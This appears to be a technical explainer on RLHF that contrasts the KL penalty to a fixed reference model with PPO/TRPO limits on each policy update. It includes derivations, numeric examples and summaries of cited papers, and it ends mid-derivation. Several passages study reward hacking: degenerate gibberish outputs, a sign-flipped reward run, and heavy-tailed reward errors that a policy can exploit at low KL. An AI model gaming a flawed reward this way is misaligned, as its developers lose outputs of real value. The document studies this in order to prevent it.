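# The KL penalty to a fixed reference model and the KL limit on each policy update in RLHF

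## Which policies and which KL divergences appear in RLHF training?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their responses. It suits tasks in which a good answer is hard to specify in advance but fairly easy to recognise, such as a helpful reply or a faithful summary. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic pipeline in three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions, usually by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. Second, they collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. Third, they optimize the language model with reinforcement learning by sampling responses from it, scoring them with the reward model, and adjusting the language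 model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

Developers usually restrain the language model in two ways during the reinforcement learning step of RLHF. First, they penalize its distance from a fixed copy of the starting model. The reward model is an approximation, reliable mainly for text similar to what its human raters saw, so without this penalty the language model can drift toward text that scores well but reads badly. Second, they limit how far the model moves in one update. Each update relies on responses from a slightly earlier version of the model, and too large an update can ruin the model before the next batch of responses reveals the damage. Both restraints often take the form of a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and authors use the phrase "KL penalty" for both.

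### A language model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. A language model already has this form. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of a whole response $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$:

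$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. One can equally well treat the entire response as a single action, and many descriptions of RLHF do so because the reward model scores only complete responses. Both views are correct, but they lead to different ways of counting KL divergence.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) introduced the setup that later systems adopted. They started the policy as an exact copy of an existing language model and trained it against a reward model, while keeping the original model unchanged so that they could penalize the policy for moving away from it. They took the idea of the penalty from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues on dialogue and music.

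### One round of training

Ziegler and colleagues trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues had developed on simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). PPO works in rounds. InstructGPT, the family of instruction-following models that preceded ChatGPT, is one example, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives its settings.

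Each round, the training program starts by sampling 512 responses from the current model. The reward model scores each response, and the program deducts a penalty for departure from the SFT model. Another network, the value function, predicts the remaining reward at each token. The program compares these predictions with what followed to calculate each token's advantage, an estimate of how much better that choice turned out than the policy's average in the same position. It then splits the 512 responses into eight minibatches of 64 and takes one gradient step on each, which raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. After the eighth step, it samples 512 new responses from the updated model for the next round. The run used about 256,000 responses, or about 500 rounds and 4,000 gradient steps.

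Only the first gradient step in a round uses responses sampled from the current model, because each step changes the model while the responses stay fixed. PPO corrects for this mismatch with the probability ratio, which is the current probability of a sampled token divided by its probability at the start of the round. The correction lets the program reuse a batch, but it becomes unreliable as the ratio moves far from 1, so PPO also clips the ratio to remove the incentive for large moves. Ziegler and colleagues took four gradient steps per round, one for each pass over the batch, and Lambert describes one to four steps as common practice.

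### Four policies

This procedure involves up to four versions of the same language model.

| Policy | What it is for | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy, $\pi$ or $\pi_\theta$ | The model under training, and the eventual product | At every gradient step |
| Previous policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ (or $\pi_t$ in theory) | The starting point of the current round, from which the probability ratio measures movement | Once per round |
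| Reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | The fixed point from which the anchor penalty measures distance | Usually never during a run |
| Sampler | The source of the responses in the training batch | Whenever it receives new weights from the trainer |

Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR Else*, distinguish the reference model, which ties training to the initial instruction-tuned policy, from the previous policy, which generates the current batch and supplies the denominator of the ratio. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds that the reference is usually a frozen copy of the starting model, while the previous policy changes as training proceeds. The InstructGPT run had one reference model and 500 successive previous policies.

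The previous policy and the reference model also differ in what must be kept in memory. The ratio uses only the previous policy's probabilities for the sampled tokens, which a program can record before the first gradient step of a round. The reference model's weights must remain available throughout training because it evaluates new responses in every round.

Rane and colleagues treat the sampler and the previous policy as the same, as in textbook PPO. Large systems often separate them. Generation and training may run at the same time on different software, and Lambert points out that delays in copying weights can leave the generating software with an older model than the trainer. The sampler therefore needs its own name, even though it is the same as the previous policy in the simplest setting.

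### KL divergence and its direction

For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same set of outcomes, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{y} p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is the average of the log-ratio $\log(p/q)$ over outcomes drawn from $p$. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

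Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 50%. After some training the policy gives A 90% and B 10%. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = 0.9 \log\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = 0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$$

For the same pair of models, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is 0.37 nats and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ is 0.51. The gap widens as the policy becomes more extreme. When the policy gives A a probability of 99%, the figures are 0.64 and 1.61. As the probability of B approaches zero, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ levels off at about 0.69, while $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ grows without bound. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ levels off because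 it averages over responses that the trained policy produces, so a response the policy has almost stopped producing contributes almost nothing. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is far more sensitive to new behaviour. If the reference gave A a probability of only 0.1% and the policy raises this to 50%, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is 2.76 nats, against 0.69 in the other direction.

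RLHF's anchor penalty, the penalty for distance from the reference model, uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. Schulman and colleagues put the old policy first when they penalize movement away from it, using $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi)$. The order matters little when the two distributions are close, because both directions then give nearly the same value. If a policy's probability of giving response A rises from 50% to 51%, the KL divergence is about 0.0002 nats in either direction. Over a whole training run, the policy can move far enough from the reference for the two directions to give substantially different values.

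Authors use the terms "forward KL" and "reverse KL" inconsistently. *Probe with Participation Trophies* calls $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ the forward KL, while *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) calls it the reverse KL. Only the order of the arguments shows which divergence an author means.

### Per token and per response

A KL divergence can compare two models' choices of the next token at one position, or it can compare their distributions over complete responses. A standard identity, the chain rule, connects the two. In the form that appears in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025), the KL per response is the expected sum of the KLs per token:

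$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The expectation is over responses from $\pi$, the first argument. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) highlights this because the order of the arguments therefore also determines which policy's text is used in the comparison. The anchor penalty uses text from the current policy, while $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi)$ uses text from the previous policy, which is exactly what the batch contains in textbook PPO.

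A reported KL means little unless readers know the response length and whether the KL was summed or averaged over tokens. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted the penalty during training to hold the KL from the original model near 8 nats. Their responses were 24 tokens long, so this allowed an average of a third of a nat per token. Over a 2,000-token answer, the same 8 nats would allow only 0.004 nats per token. Allowing a third of a nat per token at that length would bring the total to almost 670 nats.

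Older RLHF work usually reports the KL summed over all the tokens in a response. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) does this in its reproduction of an early OpenAI summarization system. Two runs of its smallest model, with one billion parameters, reached about 50 and 85 nats on summaries of at most 53 tokens, or roughly 1 and 1.6 nats per token if every summary ran to the limit. Both runs did well on the training objective, even after the anchor penalty was subtracted. But a GPT model acting as judge preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and the summaries ran words together without spaces. The penalty did not prevent this failure.

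Schulman and colleagues report that one round of PPO in a robot simulation moved the policy by a KL of about 0.02. This figure is an average per action and measures the change in a single round. It can't be compared directly with the 50 and 85 nats, which are totals per response and measure the distance from a fixed model after many rounds.

### Both terms in one objective

A schematic version of what one round of RLHF tries to maximize, averaged over prompts, is

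$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]}_{\text{expected reward}} \;-\; \underbrace{\beta \,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}_{\text{anchor penalty}} \;-\; \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}})}_{\text{proximal penalty}}$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the reward penalty per nat of KL from the reference model. In the InstructGPT run $\beta$ was 0.02, so ten nats of KL reduced the reward by 0.2. The step size $\eta$ governs movement within a round, and a small $\eta$ penalizes each nat of movement heavily. Real systems seldom use the formula in this form. PPO usually replaces the proximal penalty with clipping, and He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, write PPO-based RLHF as reward minus the anchor penalty, subject to an upper limit on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi)$.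 Any penalty, hard limit or clipping rule that keeps a new policy near the previous one can be called a "proximal constraint". According to He and colleagues, the anchor penalty is meant to counter reward hacking, in which the policy earns high scores for poor responses, and the proximal constraint is meant to keep the optimization stable.

The anchor penalty changes which policy is best because it is part of the training objective. The proximal constraint is part of the optimization method and, in the ideal case, changes only how fast training reaches that policy.

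In the two-response example, suppose the reference model still gives A 50%, the previous policy gave it 89%, and the current policy gives it 90%. The KL to the reference model is 0.37 nats, and the KL to the previous policy is about 0.0005 nats. If training settles at 90%, the previous policy soon reaches 90% too, and the proximal penalty falls to zero whatever the value of $\eta$. The anchor penalty stays at $0.37\,\beta$ while the policy stays at 90%.

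Developers normally initialize the policy from the reference model, and the first previous policy is a snapshot of that same model. At the start of training, all three distributions are therefore identical, both KL divergences are zero, and the probability ratio equals 1 for every token. Huang and colleagues switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it made the ratios differ from 1 when they should not have. Throughout the first round, the schematic objective contains the same KL divergence twice, so one could merge the two terms into a single penalty with coefficient $\beta + 1/\eta$. From the second round on, the previous policy differs from the fixed reference model. In the InstructGPT run, the two were identical for eight gradient steps out of 4,000.

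People confuse the terms partly because of that shared starting point and partly because the notation and names overlap. Schulman and colleagues use $\beta$ for the coefficient of their penalty on movement from the previous policy, while Ziegler and colleagues use it for the coefficient of their penalty on distance from the original model. "Trust region" originally meant a limit on each update in deep reinforcement learning, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the KL penalty to the reference model "the trust region of RLHF".

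## What does a penalty to a fixed reference model change?

Leave out the proximal penalty for now and consider a single prompt $x$. Training then maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

If $\beta$ were zero, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring response. With a positive $\beta$, the best policy is a reweighted copy of the reference model:

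$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A response's probability under $\pi^*$ is its probability under the reference model multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. Lambert calls $\pi^*$ the "reward-tilted reference" in *Lecture 10*.

### Deriving the best policy

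The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) finds $\pi^*$ with a Lagrange multiplier. A shorter derivation, which appears in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), also shows how much every other policy falls short. Taking logarithms in the definition of $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives the reward in terms of probabilities:

$$r = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

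Now substitute this into $J$ and write the KL divergence as an average log-ratio. The reference probabilities cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] + \beta\log Z(x) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative for any other policy. So $\pi^*$ is the only maximizer, and maximizing $J$ is the same as minimizing the KL divergence to $\pi^*$. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, calls this result classical and applies it with the sampler as the reference, so the target policy changes whenever the sampler does.

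In the earlier example of a prompt with two responses, the reference model gives A and B a probability of 50% each. If A scores 1, B scores 0, and $\beta$ is 0.455, so that $e^{1/\beta}$ is 9, the best policy gives A 90%. Its expected reward is 0.9 and its penalty is 0.17, so its objective is 0.73. A policy that always gives A has a higher expected reward of 1, but its penalty is 0.32, so its objective is 0.68. Training longer or changing the step size doesn't change this ranking.

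The same formula gives the relative odds of any two responses:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

Only differences in reward matter, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt has no effect. Doubling every score has the same effect on $\pi^*$ as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the original model's responses. They used a $\beta$ of 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts and 0.1 for news articles, so the penalty for each nat of KL was 0.03 or 0.1 standard deviations of reward.

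A real language model uses the same weights for every prompt and usually can't match $\pi^*$ exactly on all of them. Training then aims for the policy with the smallest average $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ over prompts, among those the network can represent.

### Large and small coefficients

The coefficient determines how far $\pi^*$ is from the reference model. The table uses the same scores, 1 for A and 0 for B, and adds a second case in which the reference model almost never gives A.

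| $\beta$ | Factor $e^{1/\beta}$ | Best probability of A if the reference gives it 50% | Best probability of A if the reference gives it 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 0.455 | 9 | 90% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 96% |

As $\beta$ grows, the factor approaches 1 for every response and $\pi^*$ approaches the reference model. As $\beta$ shrinks toward zero, $\pi^*$ concentrates on the highest-scoring response. If several responses tie for the top score, they share the probability in proportion to their probabilities under the reference model. When $\beta$ is exactly zero, the reference model has no effect, and any mixture of the top-scoring responses is equally good.

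Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call the concentration on top-scoring responses distribution collapse. They argue that it would occur even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, because any probability given to a second-best response lowers expected reward. They also argue that a full distribution is useful even in translation or summarization, where the single best output might seem enough, because it carries information about the model's uncertainty and because a language model's single most probable output is often poor.

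A response with zero probability under the reference model has zero probability under $\pi^*$, whatever its score, because $e^{r/\beta}$ multiplies zero. Any policy that gave it a positive probability would have an infinite KL divergence from the reference. Exact zeros are rare in language models, since the usual output layer gives every token some probability, but very small probabilities are common. A policy that always gives the same response receives a penalty of $\beta\log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the response's probability under the reference. For a 50-token response whose tokens each have a 10% probability under the reference, the KL divergence is 115 nats, and the penalty is 2.3 units of reward at InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02. Ordinary sentences have probabilities this low, so the penalty discourages a policy from always using one wording, even a good one.

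### When the penalty is equivalent to a KL ball

Instead of charging for each nat, one could forbid the policy to go further than some distance $\varepsilon$ from the reference model:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \varepsilon$$

The allowed policies form a "KL ball" of radius $\varepsilon$ around the reference model. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that each penalized problem has an equivalent constrained problem, and vice versa, provided that the coefficient may take any value from zero to infinity. In the two-response example, a radius of 0.37 nats and a $\beta$ of 0.455 both lead to the policy that gives A 90%. The policy that always gives A is 0.69 nats from the reference model, so a radius of 1 nat excludes no policy and corresponds to $\beta = 0$. A radius of zero allows only the reference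 model, which no finite $\beta$ achieves.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves a similar lemma for a different KL limit that it adds to the RLHF objective, and the same reasoning applies here. Expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, the ball is convex, and at least one policy (the reference model) lies strictly inside it. The problem therefore satisfies Slater's condition, so there is a multiplier that turns the limit into a penalty. If the limit excludes the policy that would otherwise be best, the multiplier is positive and the new optimum lies on the boundary of the ball.

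The $\beta$ that matches a given radius depends on the rewards. A single limit on the average KL over all prompts corresponds to one shared $\beta$, and prompts with large differences in score then account for more of that average. A separate limit for each prompt corresponds to a separate $\beta$ for each. The penalty and the limit are equivalent only at the optimum. During training, a hard limit has no effect until the policy reaches the boundary, while a penalty acts as soon as the policy differs from the reference. The argument also assumes that one can choose probabilities freely. Optimizing a neural network's weights is not a convex problem, so penalized and constrained training runs may produce different policies.

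Some authors call the anchor penalty a trust region in the sense of this equivalence, and Lambert writes of a "KL budget" that training uses up. Both terms suit a ball around a fixed centre, inside which one trusts the reward model. If the ball has a radius of 10 nats, the policy stays within 10 nats of the reference however many rounds it trains. A limit on each update has a new centre every round, so a policy that moves at most 0.02 nats per round can end up hundreds of nats from where it began.

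### Where the penalty came from

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to melodies and to molecules written as strings of characters. The researchers trained a recurrent network on existing examples, kept a fixed copy, and then trained the network further with rewards for following music theory or for drug-like properties. Their objective was $\mathbb{E}[r]/c - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which has the same maximizer as $J$ with $c$ in place of $\beta$. These hand-written rewards are incomplete, since a melody can obey the rules and still be dull. The researchers therefore wanted the network to learn mostly from data and to use the reward only to correct particular faults. Earlier systems had also started from a pretrained model, but reinforcement learning then overwrote what the model had learned.

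They compared this objective with a simpler one that adds the fixed model's log-probability to the reward. The difference is visible when the KL term is split in two:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)] + H(\pi)$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, which measures how varied its output is. The simpler objective contains only the first part, and its best policy always produces the same sequence. The entropy term makes a varied policy optimal.

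*Sequence Tutor* already distinguishes a fixed reference from a moving one. One of its algorithms generalizes Ψ-learning, a 2012 method that penalized divergence from the previous iteration's policy. Jaques and colleagues explain that the original method still solved the unmodified reward problem and used the KL term only to make updates conservative. They changed the solution by replacing the previous policy with the fixed pretrained model.

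### The penalty in the first RLHF language models

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues implemented the penalty by changing the reward of each response:

$$R = r - \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

The average of the log-ratio over the policy's own responses is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, so PPO could maximize $J$ without changing the algorithm. If the policy produces a response less often than the reference model does, the log-ratio is negative and $R$ exceeds $r$. At the optimum, every response to a prompt $x$ has the same $R$, $\beta\log Z(x)$, so moving probability from one response to another no longer helps.

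"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" gives three purposes for the KL penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, and, in the experiments on continuing fiction in a given style, it is part of the task definition. People judged only the style of a continuation, such as how happy it was, and the developers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. For that task, $\pi^*$, the optimal policy under the penalty, is closer to what the developers wanted than the highest-reward response is, so they would have no reason to remove the penalty even if they had a perfect optimizer.

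Runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target $D^*$ for the total KL and adjusted $\beta$ during training. The program computed the relative error of the current KL, $(D - D^*)/D^*$, and capped it at 0.2 in either direction. With $e$ for the capped error, the new coefficient was

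$$\beta_{\text{new}} = (1 + 0.1\,e)\,\beta$$

Suppose the target KL is 8 nats and the current KL is 12. The relative error is 0.5, the cap reduces it to 0.2, and $\beta$ rises by 2%. At that rate, doubling $\beta$ takes about 35 adjustments. When the KL is below the target, $\beta$ falls, which lets the policy move further from the reference model. The controller thus adjusts $\beta$ to keep the policy near a chosen distance from the reference model. PPO's own adaptive coefficient works similarly but measures distance from the previous policy. The targets were 8 nats for tests with an artificial reward, 6 for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment. According to Lambert, most later recipes went back to a small constant $\beta$ or dropped the penalty term.

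The artificial reward was the log-odds, according to a classifier of Amazon reviews, that a continuation was positive. Because they knew this reward exactly, Ziegler and colleagues could estimate what $\pi^*$ would achieve by sampling many continuations from the original model and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. They plotted this optimal reward against KL, alongside their trained policies. After 2 million continuations, the number in their main experiments, the policies earned clearly less than the optimum at the same KL. Longer training closed most of the gap, so $\pi^*$ was a good description of where training was heading. The comparison covers only moderate KL values because the number of samples that the weighting method needs grows roughly like $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, about 22,000 at 10 nats and almost 500 million at 20.

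Without the penalty, the policy answered unrelated passages of fiction with the same string, which began "These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier gave such text a score of about 8, or a 99.97% probability of being positive. Ziegler and colleagues also tried a bonus for entropy alone, with a target of 30 nats. The output became a little more varied ("Love this ride instantly tightly") but was still gibberish, and its score was about the same. An entropy bonus keeps $H(\pi)$ from the split above but drops the reference model's log-probability. In this experiment, rewarding variety alone did not keep the text readable, though the evidence is a handful of samples from one small task.

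An accident during the same project showed what can happen under the penalty when the reward is badly wrong. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward while training continued to favour natural language. The researchers had told labelers to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, and the model soon produced nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. The text was fluent, which is the purpose of the penalty, but its content was the worst possible by the researchers' standard.

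### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues interpret $\pi^*$ as the result of updating a belief. The reference model is the prior, the distribution before any evidence. The factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence from the reward, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior, the distribution after that evidence. In the two-response example, the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the evidence favours A by 9 to 1, so the posterior probability of A is 90%.

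To make this precise, they assume that rewards are never positive and define an event $O$ whose probability, given a response, is $e^{r}$. If $r$ is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, then $O$ is the event that it is inoffensive. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of the reference model's responses given $O$ is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r}/Z$, which is $\pi^*$ with $\beta = 1$. Dividing the reward by $\beta$ covers the other cases. Jensen's inequality then gives, for any policy,

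$$\log p(O) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The right-hand side is the RLHF objective, and the gap between the two sides is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Statisticians call this method variational inference. They maximize a lower bound of this kind to approximate a posterior that they can't sample from directly.

This view usefully separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. Developers can use reinforcement learning, or they can sample from the reference model and discard unacceptable responses, which needs no training. When a model behaves badly, they can ask whether $\pi^*$ was a poor target or training failed to get close to it. The model trained without a penalty produced gibberish because its target was poor. The gap in the reward curve after 2 million continuations arose because training didn't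 approximate the target closely enough.

Korbak and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They point out that reward maximization degenerates without a KL term, whereas a method that minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$ and isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning gives comparable results. That is a fair argument about what makes the objective work, but the reinforcement learning and Bayesian descriptions of it are exactly equivalent, so choosing between them doesn't change what a given RLHF run optimizes. They also acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why expected reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL, and that it offers little help in choosing settings. For example, $\beta$ determines how strongly a difference in score counts as evidence, but Bayes' rule doesn't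 determine its value.

### What the penalty cannot do for a wrong reward

Suppose the reward model's score is the sum of a response's true value $V$ and an error $X$. Then the optimal policy $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(V+X)/\beta}$, so an extra point of error raises a response's odds as much as an extra point of true value. A larger $\beta$ weakens both effects equally, and so does a tighter limit on the KL divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

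The penalty is used in the hope that the reward model's errors stay small near the reference model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail however close the policy stays to the reference model if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that they take extreme values more often than any exponential distribution would allow. The paper proves that if the scores of the reference model's responses are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high expected score with an arbitrarily small KL from the reference model. If the true value of the responses is not also heavy-tailed, then in the limit such a policy's responses are no better than the reference model's.

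In the proof, the policy raises the probability of a few extreme responses. Suppose the chance that a response from the reference model scores above $t$ is $1/t^3$. If the policy produces responses that score above 1,000 in 1% of cases and otherwise behaves like the reference model, its expected score rises by at least 10 and the KL is 0.15 nats. With a threshold of 1,000,000 and a probability of 0.001%, the expected score also rises by at least 10, but the KL is only 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding $t$ is $e^{-t}$, the same two changes give KLs of 9.9 and 10 nats, so using rarer and more extreme responses doesn't reduce the KL.

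The derivation of $\pi^*$ fails when scores are heavy-tailed. $Z(x)$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference model, is then infinite for every $\beta$, so the objective has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues expect that a controller holding the KL at a finite target, as in the 2019 experiments, would also fail, because gains from more severe errors would outweigh gains from better responses.

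Several facts limit how far this result applies to actual RLHF:

- A model with a limited response length has finitely many possible responses, so its scores are bounded and can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. What matters in practice is whether they behave that way over the range that training can reach.
- Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for extreme inputs to the larger one. A policy that used the best input they found 1% of the time would move 13 nats from the reference and gain less than 0.03 in expected score.
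- The theorem shows that bad policies with a low KL exist. Training starts from the reference model and has to find such a policy by sampling, and Kwa and colleagues note that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.
- Developers can bound the reward, for example by clipping it, which rules out the failure. Clipping has a cost when extreme outcomes really matter, as in an agent that trades stocks.

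There is also a positive result for light-tailed errors. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, bound the average size $h$ of the reward model's error under the trained policy. For every $\lambda > 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[h(y)] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\, e^{\lambda h(y)}\right]$$

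The last term depends only on the reference model. If it is finite, limiting the KL also limits the error, but if $h$ is heavy-tailed, the term is infinite and the bound is useless. Suppose the error under the reference model has roughly Gaussian tails and standard deviation $\sigma$. With the best choice of $\lambda$, the average error is then at most the reference model's mean error plus $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. This allows an increase of $4\sigma$ at 8 nats and $10\sigma$ at 50 nats. The penalty keeps the error from growing without limit, but an increase of several standard deviations can easily exceed the real improvement.

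Light tails don't guarantee a good outcome either. Kwa and colleagues prove that a weaker penalty leads to ever higher true value if the error and the value are both light-tailed and independent, and the value has no upper bound. In practice, the error and the value don't appear to be independent. In a controlled study by Gao and colleagues, true quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, even though the reward model's score kept improving. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the responses with the largest errors also tend to be bad ones. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

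Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should change the reward signal instead of only limiting how far a policy can optimize the same faulty one. Their method treats the reward model as uncertain and adds a bonus that spreads probability over several high-scoring responses. They include no KL penalty in the objective and use the distance from the reference model only to set the level of uncertainty. In their benchmark, a stronger reward model not used in training scored the method's best policy at 1.43, compared with 1.20 for PPO.

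## What does a limit on each update change?

Training needs a limit on each policy update even when the reward is perfect, because it estimates advantages from the previous policy's responses. The further the new policy moves from the previous one, the less those estimates apply to it.

### Why the estimates hold only near the previous policy

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, start from an exact formula for the effect of an update. Write $G(\pi)$ for a policy's expected total reward, $d_\pi(s)$ for how often the policy reaches situation $s$, and $A_{\text{old}}(s,a)$ for the advantage of action $a$ under the previous policy. Then

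$$G(\pi) = G(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \sum_s d_{\pi}(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, A_{\text{old}}(s,a)$$

The program can't evaluate this sum, because $d_\pi$ depends on a policy that hasn't generated anything yet. It uses $d_{\pi_{\text{old}}}$ instead, which gives an approximation $L(\pi)$ called the surrogate. At the previous policy, $L$ and $G$ have the same value and the same gradient, so a small enough step that improves $L$ also improves $G$, but this doesn't establish how small the step has to be.

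Suppose the previous policy begins 1% of its answers with a certain opening. An update raises this to 50% and, because the same weights produce every token, also makes the text after that opening worse by one unit of reward. The surrogate still uses the opening's old frequency, so the worse text lowers the surrogate by 0.01 but lowers the actual expected reward by 0.5.

Treating the whole response as a single action removes this error, because the only situations are then prompts, which the policy doesn't choose, but sampling error remains. A response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the old policy appears in only about one in twenty batches of 512 responses to the same prompt. If it does appear and the new policy gives it a probability of 10%, its probability ratio is 1,000, and it outweighs the other 511 samples combined.

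### TRPO's limit on the KL divergence

Schulman and colleagues prove a lower bound on the reward of any new policy:

$$G(\pi) \;\ge\; L(\pi) - C \max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

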